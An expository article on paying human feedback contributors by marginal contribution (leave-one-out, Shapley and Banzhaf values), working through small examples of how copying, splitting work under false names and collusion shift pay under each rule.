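# Gaming marginal-contribution pay for human feedback

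## Paying people for what their feedback adds

Marginal-contribution pay bases each person's earnings on how much their work improves a shared result. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what it earns together, and its best-known formula dates from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Machine-learning researchers have since used the same method to value training data, and some have proposed using it to pay the people who supply the data.

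The people whose judgements train and check AI systems compare a chatbot's answers, label its mistakes, report flaws, and sometimes write a rationale, which explains why an answer is bad. An oversight contributor is any person or firm that submits such work, under one or more accounts. Paying contributors for the value they add is appealing, but it is risky because people who know how a formula sets their pay can shape their work to suit the formula.

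### From a judgement to a changed model

*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score r. They assume that response A beats response B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The developers then tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization is a shortcut that skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the comparisons.

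A bare comparison carries little information. The annotator may have weighed correctness against politeness and safety, but, as *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) points out, the model receives a single signal and has to infer the reasons behind it. Written rationales supply some of the missing information. Just and colleagues attached a rationale to each comparison and trained the model to produce the rationale as well as the choice, which cut the data it needed by up to a factor of three. A language model wrote those rationales, though, so the experiment is better evidence for rationales in general than for human ones. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) instead builds people's safety justifications into the preference label itself.

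*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is a good guide to a pipeline that uses human rationales from end to end. The researchers wanted to stop AI agents from revealing private details in messages they send on a user's behalf. They recruited 599 people through the research platform Prolific and showed them pairs of candidate messages. Annotators marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the task needed, then chose the better message and wrote a rationale of at least a minimum length. A language model scored how specific the rationales were, and the researchers reviewed annotators with many poor scores by hand and removed the bad ones. That left 3,516 annotations on 1,350 pairs.

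The rationales were then used to train the agent. The agent wrote several new messages for a prompt. A language-model judge read what the human annotators had written about that prompt and compared the messages in pairs, scoring each pair from −2 to +2. Each message's reward was its average margin over the others. The same annotations also made language-model judges more reliable when Tamber and colleagues used them to evaluate agents. One person's written feedback can therefore affect both how a model behaves and how its developers evaluate it.

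### What feedback work pays for now

Much of the work pays by the hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Rates vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes the top of the market, while the 160 American data workers surveyed for AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reported a median of $15 an hour. The data supplier Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

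Other projects pay by the item, so a vague rationale that takes a minute earns as much as a careful one that takes ten. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation practice, concludes that flat rates favour speed over accuracy and leave careful annotators with very low effective wages. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project that paid outside annotators per conversation and in-house annotators by the hour. Its authors expected pay per conversation to encourage quantity and hourly pay to discourage it, but the project was not a controlled test of pay. Hourly pay can also work like piecework when each task comes with a time estimate. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, more than half of the workers who received such estimates said the estimates were often too short to do the task accurately.

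Some schemes reward volume on purpose. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test for language models, pays contributors 50 cents per question-and-answer pair for up to 500 pairs and 60 cents for 501 to 800, and the higher rate applies to the whole batch. Before bonuses, 500 pairs earn 250 dollars and 501 pairs earn 300.60. The 501st pair therefore earns the contributor an extra 50.60 dollars, though it very likely adds no more to the test than the 500th.

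Quality checks help because they can establish that work is sound, but they can't show whether many other people have already made the same point. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), for example, pays a base salary for office tasks, gives the best-scoring quarter of each day's acceptable annotators 1.5 times the base, and awards no points for work that fails its first inspection. Checks for agreement may even penalize an annotator who notices something new. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgements per sample and kept the three that agreed most closely, which is a sensible way to remove noise but could also discard the judgement of the one annotator who spotted a subtle error.

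Paying for added value is attractive because it gives contributors a reason to look where nobody else has looked. The first rationale to expose a flaw earns a lot, while the fortieth to expose the same flaw earns almost nothing.

### Measuring what a submission adds

Paying for marginal contributions starts with a value function v(S), which gives the quality of the result when the developers use only the submissions in the set S. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues, 2025) suggests two versions for preference data: the average score that a reward model gives the tuned model on fixed prompts, or the tuned model's accuracy at ranking pairs it has not seen. With no submissions, v measures the quality of the original model. Subtracting that baseline is convenient because it makes v of the empty set 0, so a contributor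 earns nothing for teaching the model what it already does well.

The marginal contribution of submission i to a set S of other submissions is the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). A pay rule has to decide which sets S to look at. Leave-one-out credit looks at just one, the set of all the others. With N for the full set of n submissions,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

The Shapley value looks at all of them. Imagine the submissions arriving one at a time in random order, and credit each with the rise in v at the moment it arrives. Averaging over every possible order gives

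$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where |S| is the number of submissions in S and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Banzhaf value drops the story about orders and gives every set the same weight:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

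All three belong to one family, the semivalues. A semivalue is any weighted average of marginal contributions in which the weight on a set depends only on its size:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_{|S|}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_s\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{s}w_s=1.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of size s, so the last condition makes the weights on all the sets add up to 1.

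| Rule | Weight on each set of s other submissions | With three submissions: s = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 if s = n − 1, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Shapley | s!(n − s − 1)!/n! | 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) proved in *Value Theory Without Efficiency* that every semivalue that applies consistently to groups of any size corresponds to some way of choosing t, the probability that each other submission is present, independently of the rest. Setting t to 1 gives leave-one-out credit, setting it to one half gives the Banzhaf value, and drawing it uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the Shapley value.

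Suppose Ana points out that an assistant reveals medical details to people who don't need them, and fixing that flaw is worth 60 points. Ben points out an unrelated flaw worth 40, so their rationales are worth 100 together. Ana's rationale adds 60 if it arrives first and 100 − 40 = 60 if it arrives after Ben's. Ben's adds 40 in either order. Semivalues, which include leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf, are weighted averages of these marginal contributions, so they all pay Ana 60 and Ben 40. Game theorists call such a game additive because the value of a set is the sum of its members' separate values.

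The rules pay different amounts when submissions interact. Submissions are substitutes when they make each other less useful, as two reports of the same flaw do, and complements when they make each other more useful. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's lecture slides *The Shapley Value* give an extreme case of complements, a group that produces something worth 1 if everyone takes part and nothing otherwise. With three members, removing any one of them destroys the whole value, so leave-one-out credit gives each member 1 and the payer owes 3 for a result worth 1. The Shapley value gives each a third. The Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, which leaves a quarter unpaid unless the payer normalises the payments by rescaling them to match the total.

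The Shapley value pays out exactly the total value because Shapley derived it from conditions that a fair division should meet. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, lists the standard ones. Budget balance, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the payments to add up to the value of all the submissions together. Symmetry requires equal pay for two submissions that would add the same amount to any set of others. A submission that never adds anything must earn nothing. If v is the sum of two separate tests, additivity requires the pay under v to equal the pay under the first test plus the pay under the second. Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. Dubey and colleagues obtained the semivalues by dropping budget balance, while still requiring that nobody's credit be negative when extra submissions never lower the value.

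Budget balance matters when the values determine payments, but Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, note that researchers who only want to rank data points can do without it. Wang and Jia were concerned with noise instead. They trained an image classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting rankings of individual images were almost unrelated. The average correlation between runs, where 1 means identical rankings, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley. They proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise before it puts two data points in the wrong order. The effect of a contributor's whole batch of rationales should be easier to measure than the tiny effect of one image among thousands, but the experiment is still a reason to avoid paying for small differences.

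The choice of value function, v, is another weakness. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that small and defensible changes to this function can move a lot of credit from one data point to another. In this analysis, the party that values the data is the one cheating, so even honest contributors can lose out.

### The economic case, and what exists

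The best theoretical argument for paying this way comes from Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*. They consider a platform with a fixed budget B and contributors who each know their own costs and decide whether to take part. The platform can't see the costs. It pays each participant the share of the budget that corresponds to their leave-one-out credit:

$$p_i = B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)},$$

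where S is now the set of people who joined. Suppose v has diminishing returns, so that a submission never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one, and extra submissions never reduce it. Then the payments stay within the budget, and there is always a stable outcome, in which no participant would rather leave and no outsider would rather join. If no single contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every stable outcome delivers at least 47 per cent of the best value that the platform could have bought with full knowledge of the costs. The guarantee approaches one half as individual costs shrink, and no fixed rule that ignores costs can promise more than half. Sharing the budget by Shapley value does worse on one count, since for some value functions no stable outcome exists at all.

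This result is encouraging for a lab that can't tell how much work it takes to write a good rationale. However, it assumes diminishing returns, which fails when contributions complement each other. A more important limit is that contributors in the basic model can only join or stay out, so it doesn't cover people who open a second account or submit someone else's work.

Pay by marginal contribution exists outside human feedback. In May 2026 Parallel (2026), a company that provides web search for AI agents, launched Index, which pays participating websites according to an estimate of each source's Shapley value in the work an agent does. Index makes the estimate for a particular task when the agent uses the pages, so it doesn't require retraining a model. Training feedback requires much more computation, because a direct calculation of Shapley values needs a separately tuned model for every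 non-empty set of contributors, which for twenty contributors means 1,048,575 training runs. Tamine and colleagues estimate the values of preference datasets with one run per source, but they don't use those values to pay anyone. Paying for rationales this way is still a proposal, and as far as public documents show, no human-feedback pipeline pays its contributors by leave-one-out credit, the Shapley value or any other semivalue, although a private contract could be an exception.

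Anyone who adopts marginal-contribution pay should expect four manipulations. Splitting means dividing one's own work into parts and submitting them under one's own name and one or more false names, or Sybils. Replication means submitting one's own work more than once, word for word or reworded. Copying means submitting another contributor's work as one's own. The fourth manipulation is building a submission to score well on v, whether or not it improves the model. Ana would gain nothing by splitting her rationale into parts whose values add up to 60, but real submissions overlap and depend on one another.

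## A worked example: copying and splitting a rationale

Ana's rationale about leaked medical details is worth 60 points when nobody else has noticed the problem. The small games below show how her pay and her potential profit from extra accounts change when other people's work overlaps with hers or depends on it. They assume that the payer measures v exactly, that accounts cost nothing, and that a copy adds nothing once the original is in the set. The last assumption is the least likely to hold in real training, because feeding a learner ten copies of an example can shift the trained model, as Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*.

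### Two people explain the same flaw

Suppose Dan, working separately, explains the same leak equally well. Either rationale is enough to fix it, so v is 60 with either one or both. Removing just one leaves v at 60, so Ana and Dan each get a leave-one-out credit of 0. Under the Shapley value, whichever rationale arrives first adds 60 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each earns 30. The Banzhaf value also gives each 30, the average of the 60 a rationale adds to the empty set and the 0 it adds to the set containing the other.

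Now Ana submits her rationale again under a second account. Each of the three submissions comes first in a third of the orders and earns a Shapley value of 20, so Ana collects 40 and Dan 20. The model is no better, and Ana's extra 10 points come from Dan's pay. With three copies she collects 45. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, used this game, with two sellers of identical data, to argue that a fair division of revenue needs protection against replication. They also rejected leave-one-out credit because it pays both sellers nothing for data that may be very useful.

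The Banzhaf value takes away Ana's profit from copying. With three submissions, each one could join four different sets of the others but adds value only to the empty set. Each therefore earns 60/4 = 15, and Ana's two accounts together earn 30, the same as before. A third copy cuts the payment per submission to 60/8 = 7.5 and her total to 22.5. Dan's pay still drops to 15 after Ana's second copy and to 7.5 after her third, so a rival who wants to hurt him can halve his pay without reducing her own.

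These are raw Banzhaf payments, which add up to 45 after the second copy. If the payer normalises them to pay out the full 60, the three equal submissions get 20 each and Ana's total is back to 40. Normalising removes the protection in this game.

Two explanations of the same flaw are rarely equally good. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) accounts for uneven quality when crediting the web pages behind an AI search engine's answer. It breaks the answer into key points and values a set of sources by the best support it offers for each point. Suppose Ana's explanation is worth 60 alone, Dan's is worth 40, and the pair is worth 60. Ana and Dan share the first 40 points equally and Ana keeps the other 20, so the Shapley value pays her 40 and him 20. Either of them could gain 6.67 by submitting twice. That would raise Ana's pay by a sixth and Dan's by a third, so Dan, whose explanation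 is weaker, would gain proportionally more.

### Two halves of one argument

In the next game Ana explains why a certain disclosure is harmful, and Dan supplies the evidence that the assistant makes it. Neither submission is convincing alone, so v is 60 with both and 0 with only one. Under the Shapley value, whoever completes the argument gets the credit, and averaging over the two possible orders again gives 30 each. The Banzhaf value is also 30 each. Leave-one-out credit pays 60 to each of them, so the payer owes 120 for an improvement worth 60.

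Ana can now profit by splitting her reasoning into two parts, both indispensable, and submitting them under separate names. Each of the three submissions arrives last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 and Ana collects 40. Burnat and Davidson use a game of this form to prove that paying every account its exact Shapley value can't rule out profitable false names. The raw Banzhaf value pays 15 per submission, so Ana still collects 30. Leave-one-out credit does worst because it pays 60 for each indispensable part. Ana's total doubles to 120, and splitting into three would bring her 180.

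Choosing the wrong manipulation costs Ana money under the Shapley value. If she duplicates her reasoning here instead of splitting it, Dan's evidence completes the argument unless it arrives first of the three, so his share rises to 40 and hers falls to 20. Her share also falls to 20 if she takes the flaw they both explained fully and splits her explanation into two parts that are useless separately. To profit, she needs some idea of what other people have submitted. If she thinks the two situations are equally likely, her expected gain from duplicating is zero.

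### Somebody copies Ana

Suppose instead that only Ana has found the leak. All three rules pay her 60. Cal then submits a copy of her rationale. Under both the Shapley value and the raw Banzhaf value, Ana and Cal now get 30 each, so Cal has in effect stolen half of her pay. If Cal submits a second copy, his Banzhaf total stays at 30 while Ana's drops to 15.

Leave-one-out credit pays Ana and Cal nothing. Cal has no financial reason to copy, but a rival with a grudge could wipe out Ana's income this way. A dishonest payer could also plant the copy to get a 60-point improvement for free.

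Cal's copy produces the same value function v as Dan's honest, independent explanation, so a rule based only on v must pay them the same. Telling them apart requires other information, such as when each submission arrived. Burnat and Davidson describe a similar problem, in which two identical submissions may come from one person with two accounts or from two people who happened to send the same thing.

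Ana could respond by resubmitting her own work. If she has *a* copies in the pool and Cal has *c*, the Shapley value gives her *a*/(*a* + *c*) of the 60 points. With two copies each, they would be back to 30 points apiece, but the developers would have more duplicates to process. Under the raw Banzhaf value, each would get 15 points with two copies each.

### Unrelated findings

Splitting a rationale doesn't change its author's total pay when the parts don't interact. Suppose Ana's 60-point rationale covers two separate leaks worth 35 and 25, and Ben's unrelated finding is still worth 40. If Ana submits the leaks under two names, one always adds 35 and the other 25, whatever else is in the set, so every semivalue still pays her 60.

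| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Dan explain the same flaw | Ana 0, Dan 0 | Ana 30, Dan 30 | Ana 30, Dan 30 |
| Ana submits hers twice | Ana 0, Dan 0 | Ana 40, Dan 20 | Ana 30, Dan 15 |
| Ana submits hers three times | Ana 0, Dan 0 | Ana 45, Dan 15 | Ana 22.5, Dan 7.5 |
| Ana's reasoning needs Dan's evidence | Ana 60, Dan 60 | Ana 30, Dan 30 | Ana 30, Dan 30 |
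| Ana splits hers into two indispensable parts | Ana 120, Dan 60 | Ana 40, Dan 20 | Ana 30, Dan 15 |
| Only Ana finds the flaw | Ana 60 | Ana 60 | Ana 60 |
| Cal copies her rationale | Ana 0, Cal 0 | Ana 30, Cal 30 | Ana 30, Cal 30 |
| Ana and Ben find unrelated flaws | Ana 60, Ben 40 | Ana 60, Ben 40 | Ana 60, Ben 40 |
| Ana splits hers into separate findings | Ana 60, Ben 40 | Ana 60, Ben 40 | Ana 60, Ben 40 |

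### How the gain grows with the number of names

The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose n contributors hold one submission each, and the total value is V. Either any one submission is enough to produce V, or all of them are necessary. One contributor then submits under k names, copying the submission in the first case and splitting it in the second. There are now n + k − 1 interchangeable submissions.

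Budget balance and symmetry settle the Shapley payments. Each submission earned V/n before the manipulation and earns V/(n + k − 1) after it, and the manipulator collects k of the new payments. The manipulation gain, meaning total pay afterwards divided by honest pay, is

$$G_{\text{Shapley}}=\frac{kV/(n+k-1)}{V/n}=\frac{nk}{n+k-1}.$$

For the Banzhaf value, each submission adds V to exactly one set of the others. That is the empty set when any one submission is enough, and the set of all the others when every submission is necessary. With m submissions, a single set has weight 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, so

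$$G_{\text{Banzhaf}}=\frac{kV/2^{\,n+k-2}}{V/2^{\,n-1}}=\frac{k}{2^{\,k-1}}.$$

The Shapley gain is above 1 whenever n and k are both at least 2, and it increases with the number of honest contributors. A second name multiplies Ana's pay by 1.33 when only she and Dan have found the flaw, and by 1.82 when ten people have found it. The amounts are smaller with ten people, since each earns 6 honestly and a second name raises Ana's pay to 10.91. As k increases, the gain approaches n, so the manipulator ends up with almost the whole value. At n = 1 the gain is exactly 1, because a sole discoverer has nobody to take money from.

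The Banzhaf gain for k names is k/2ᵏ⁻¹ regardless of n, which is 1 for two names, 0.75 for three and 0.5 for four. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) derives how copies change the weight on each set of other people's submissions. For replication, its formula gives the same gain in any game, symmetrical or not, that has diminishing returns and where a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. This holds even if the work overlaps only partly with other people's. Tests on trained models, described in a later section, roughly match the formulas.

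Even a modest cost per account limits the damage under the Shapley value. Burnat and Davidson calculate that going from k names to k + 1 adds V(n − 1)/[(n + k − 1)(n + k)] to a person's payment. In the example with Ana and Dan, Ana's second name is worth 10 points, her third 5 and her fourth 3. If opening an account costs the equivalent of 6 points, Ana stops at two names.

### Why overlap and dependence give the same numbers

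It may look like a coincidence that the Shapley and Banzhaf columns are the same whether Ana and Dan duplicate each other or need each other. The explanation is duality. Every game v has a dual game, which values a set of submissions by how much the payer would lose without it:

$$v^*(S)=v(N)-v(N\setminus S).$$

When either rationale alone fixes the flaw, the payer loses nothing by removing one and 60 by removing both. The dual game is therefore worth 60 for the pair and 0 for either rationale alone, the same as the game in which Ana's reasoning needs Dan's evidence. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, proves the general version for voting, where the dual measures a group's power to block a proposal rather than pass it. If any member can pass a proposal alone, blocking it requires all of them.

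The next step is to compare marginal contributions. Adding submission i to S in the dual game changes the value by

$$v^*(S\cup\{i\})-v^*(S)=v(N\setminus S)-v\bigl(N\setminus(S\cup\{i\})\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is what i adds, in the original game, to all the other submissions outside S. With m submissions in total, a marginal contribution to a set of size s in the dual is a marginal contribution to a set of size m − 1 − s in the original. A semivalue pays the same in both games if it gives those two sizes equal weight. The Shapley weight s!(m − 1 − s)!/m! doesn't change when s and m − 1 − s are swapped, and the Banzhaf weight is the same for every set. In terms of arrival orders, the first rationale earns the 60 when the rationales overlap, and the last one earns it when they depend on each other. Ana is equally likely to be first or last in a random order, so her expected pay is the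 same in both cases.

Leave-one-out credit pays 0 in one game and 60 in the other because it counts only what a rationale adds to the largest set. An overlapping rationale adds nothing to that set, while an indispensable one adds the full value.

Manipulations also have duals. The dual of duplicating a submission, where either copy is enough, is splitting it into two parts that are both necessary. So every profitable replication has a matching profitable split, and Ana loses the same 10 points from either of the two mistaken manipulations described earlier. The duality also applies beyond all-or-nothing cases. *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that the dual of a game with strictly increasing returns has strictly diminishing returns, and vice versa.

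Duality also limits how much a different choice of weights can help. In a semivalue where each other submission is present with a fixed probability t, each of m submissions earns V(1 − t)ᵐ⁻¹ if any one is enough and Vtᵐ⁻¹ if all are necessary. Adding a second name therefore multiplies the manipulator's pay by 2(1 − t) in the first game and by 2t in the second. Lowering one factor raises the other, and only t = ½, the Banzhaf value, keeps both from exceeding 1.

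### Which rationales overlap and which depend on each other

Rationales are substitutes when they would teach the model the same lesson. Two annotators may quote the same false sentence, or one may give a general rule that already covers the other's example. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, give the simplest case, where two people hold the same information, so the second adds nothing once the first has spoken. Rationales are most likely to overlap on popular and easily noticed flaws, which an annotator can often guess. Replication is therefore easier to plan than splitting, which pays only if the contributor's parts are necessary to something valuable.

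Research on long documents shows how easily overlap can distort the results of a test that removes one item at a time. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about reports and filings, which often state a fact more than once, for instance in a chart and again in a summary. They first hid the passage that a benchmark listed as the source of the answer, then hid every passage containing the fact. Where a second copy existed, 41 to 56 per cent of the answers that four models had got right stayed right after the first step but not after the second. In those cases, leave-one-out credit would have given the listed passage little or nothing, although the answer depended on the fact in it. The study tested models reading documents, so it doesn't show how often human rationales repeat each other.

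Rationales are complements when each supplies a step that the other lacks. For example, one annotator may know that a patient takes a certain drug, and another may know that the drug is dangerous with the treatment the assistant recommended. In Neyman and Roughgarden's extreme case, two people each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the bits match. Both bits together give the answer, but one alone is no help. A long argument by one person can have the same structure, which makes it a candidate for splitting.

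Whether copying or splitting earns more also depends on what the payer tests. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) describes a pair of signals that each have two components. The first components duplicate each other, while the second are useless until somebody combines them. The signals are substitutes overall if the reward for what the first components reveal is slightly larger, and complements if the reward for what the second components reveal is slightly larger. Two rationales could behave the same way if both name the same leak but each describes only half of the exception the assistant should respect. A value function that mainly tests for the leak would then favour copying, and one that mainly tests the exception would favour splitting.

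## Splitting votes and using false names: results from cooperative game theory

Ana profited from splitting her rationale only when other people's work depended on it and each part was indispensable. Game theorists have studied a more general case, in which people hold different amounts of the same thing and can divide it however they like. Their results concern voting and bargaining, not trained models, but they place firm limits on how well a payment rule can guard against extra names.

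### Dividing a block of votes

In a weighted voting game, each player has a weight, and a group wins if its weights add up to at least a quota q. The value v(S) of a group S is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Game theorists write such a game as [q; w₁, …, wₙ]. The usual example is a parliament, with parties as players and seats as weights. In *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2011) asked how much a player can change its pay by splitting its weight between two names.

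Feedback work could have the same structure. Suppose a developer fixes a flaw only after collecting enough documented cases of it, and the fix is worth 60 points. Ana, Ben and Dan each have two cases, all different. If the developer needs all six, the game is [6; 2, 2, 2] and the Shapley value pays each person 20. If Ana instead submits her two cases under separate names, the game becomes [6; 2, 2, 1, 1]. All four submissions are necessary, so each earns 15 and Ana collects 30.

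If five cases are enough, the same split costs Ana half her pay. Before the split, the developer still needs all three people, because any two have only four cases between them, so Ana again earns 20. After the split, the developer can do without either one of her cases, but not both. Each of her submissions completes the five only if it arrives after Ben's and Dan's and before her other one. That happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each submission earns 5 and Ana collects 10.

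The table gives Ana's total pay before and after the split.

| Cases needed | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Normalised Banzhaf | Raw Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 → 120 | 20 → 30 | 20 → 30 | 15 → 15 |
| 5 | 60 → 0 | 20 → 10 | 20 → 15 | 15 → 15 |
| 4 | 0 → 0 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 30 → 30 |

Splitting a player in two never changes the player's total raw Banzhaf payment. A player is pivotal for a losing group if joining it makes the group win. Aziz and Paterson (2009), in *False name manipulations in weighted voting games*, show that the two parts together are pivotal for exactly twice as many groups as the original player was. The extra name also doubles the number of groups that a player could join, so the parts' combined average stays the same.

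Normalising removes this protection because it divides Ana's payment by everybody's total, and her split changes what Ben and Dan earn. When the developer needs six cases, their raw payments fall from 15 to 7.5 each, so Ana's unchanged 15 becomes half of the total. When five are enough, their payments rise to 22.5 each and her share falls to a quarter. The same split can also lower a player's share under the Shapley value and raise it under the normalised Banzhaf value. In the game [5; 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], splitting changes the two-vote player's share from 2/5 to 1/3 under the Shapley value and from 5/17 to 1/3 under the normalised Banzhaf value.

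As with copying, the gain disappears if everyone splits. If Ana, Ben and Dan all split when the developer needs six cases, each again gets 20 under the Shapley value.

### How much a split can gain or lose

Aziz and colleagues prove that, in a game with n original players, splitting into two names can multiply a player's Shapley pay by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2. By the gain formula for two names, a player reaches this limit in the game where every player is necessary.

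A split can also cut the player's Shapley pay, to as little as 2/(n + 1) of what it was. In any order of arrival where the original player is pivotal, the two parts can take that player's place in either sequence, and one of them must then be pivotal. Each such order out of n! therefore yields at least two out of (n + 1)! in which one of the parts is pivotal, so the parts together keep at least 2/(n + 1) of the original share. With three players that is one half, which is what Ana kept when five cases were enough.

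Under the normalised Banzhaf value, splitting into two names can't more than double a player's pay either, but it can greatly reduce it. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one voter can meet the quota alone and so receives everything, while the rest have one vote each. If the big voter splits into equal halves, neither half can win alone. With 100 players at the start, the voter's share drops from 100 per cent to about 20 per cent.

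People who can open two accounts can often open twenty, so limits proved for two names don't cover every case. In *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games*, Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2021) let every voter with more than one vote split in any way. They prove that under the Shapley value these large voters together never earn more than twice their share of the votes, however they split. This limits pay relative to votes, but a voter can still gain a lot by splitting. Suppose one voter has nine votes, nine others have one each, and a decision needs all 18. Without splitting, each of the ten voters earns a tenth of the total. If the large voter splits into nine single votes, its combined share rises to a half, five times what it earned before.

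The Banzhaf value has no comparable limit. Gafni and colleagues describe a game in which one player has 3,200 of 67,200 votes, less than 5 per cent, everyone else has one vote, and winning takes half the votes. A random group of the single-vote players nearly always contains close to half of them, so the large player decides the result and takes almost all of the Banzhaf pay, raw or normalised. A payer who picks the Banzhaf value to discourage false names could badly overpay the largest contributor.

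Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard for both the Shapley and the normalised Banzhaf value, so no known method is fast in every case. This may not protect a payer, because the problem becomes tractable when the weights are small numbers. Under the Shapley value, a lone large voter can also skip the search and split into single votes. Gafni and colleagues prove that this always earns at least half as much as the best split.

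All of this assumes that votes are interchangeable and that there is one threshold. Documented cases of a single flaw fit these assumptions fairly well, but rationales that make different arguments don't.

### Merging and colluding

Merging two players is the reverse of splitting one. The game theorist Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that when two players merge, their joint raw Banzhaf value stays the same in any game, not only in voting. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, shows that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that has this property and also pays any player who adds the same amount to every group exactly that amount.

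Lehrer's property follows from a cancellation. Fix a set S of other people's submissions. The Banzhaf value credits i equally for joining S when j is absent and when j is present, and it treats j the same way. Their joint credit for this S is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}&\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]\\&+\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr]\\&=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S),\end{aligned}$$

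which is what the merged player would add.

The cancellation works only for two names. Suppose Ana is the sole contributor and has three examples of a flaw, any two of which are enough to fix it for 60 points. If she submits them all under one name, she earns 60. If she submits each under a different name, each name is pivotal when exactly one of the other two is present, which happens in two of the four possible groups of the other two names. Each name then earns 30, and Ana collects 90. If she has five examples and any three are enough, she collects 112.50 by using five names. Under raw Banzhaf pay, a third name was unprofitable in the earlier copying games, but a three-way split can be profitable, and here the extra money comes from the payer. Under the Shapley value, Ana would still earn 60 in total.

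People can also act together while keeping separate accounts. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied two kinds of agreement between two players. Under a proxy agreement, one player acts for both. Under an association agreement, whichever player arrives first brings in the resources of both. Haller proved that neither agreement changes the pair's joint Banzhaf value, but that either can lower their joint Shapley value. In the example of the developer who needs all six cases, if Ana and Ben form an association, the group succeeds as soon as it contains Dan and either of them. Dan is now pivotal unless he arrives first, so his Shapley pay rises from 20 to 40, and Ana and Ben's joint pay falls from 40 to 20.

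### Three properties that no rule can combine

Collusion neutrality requires that an agreement between players leave their joint pay unchanged. Van den Brink's *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (2012) proves that no payment rule can combine this property with budget balance and zero pay for null players, whose submissions add nothing to any group. Of these three properties, the Shapley value fails only collusion neutrality, and the Banzhaf value fails only budget balance.

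*Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) gives a proof for association agreements, and its main idea can be shown with just three people, Ana, Ben and Dan, and four games worth 60 points each. Three of the games each require a different pair, and the remaining person is a null player. The fourth requires all three people.

If Ana and Ben form an association, the games that needed Ana and Dan, Ben and Dan, or all three people become the same game, in which a group succeeds if it contains Dan and at least one of the others. Under collusion neutrality, the association doesn't change Ana and Ben's joint pay, so their joint pay must have been equal in all three original games.

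In the game where Ana and Dan are both needed, Ben earns nothing, so Ana and Ben's joint pay is just Ana's pay. In the game where Ben and Dan are both needed, it is just Ben's pay. These two amounts must be equal, so budget balance gives Dan the same remainder in both games. Repeating the argument with the other pairs shows that each person's wage is the same in both of the two-person games where they are needed. Any two of the three wages add up to 60, so each wage is 30.

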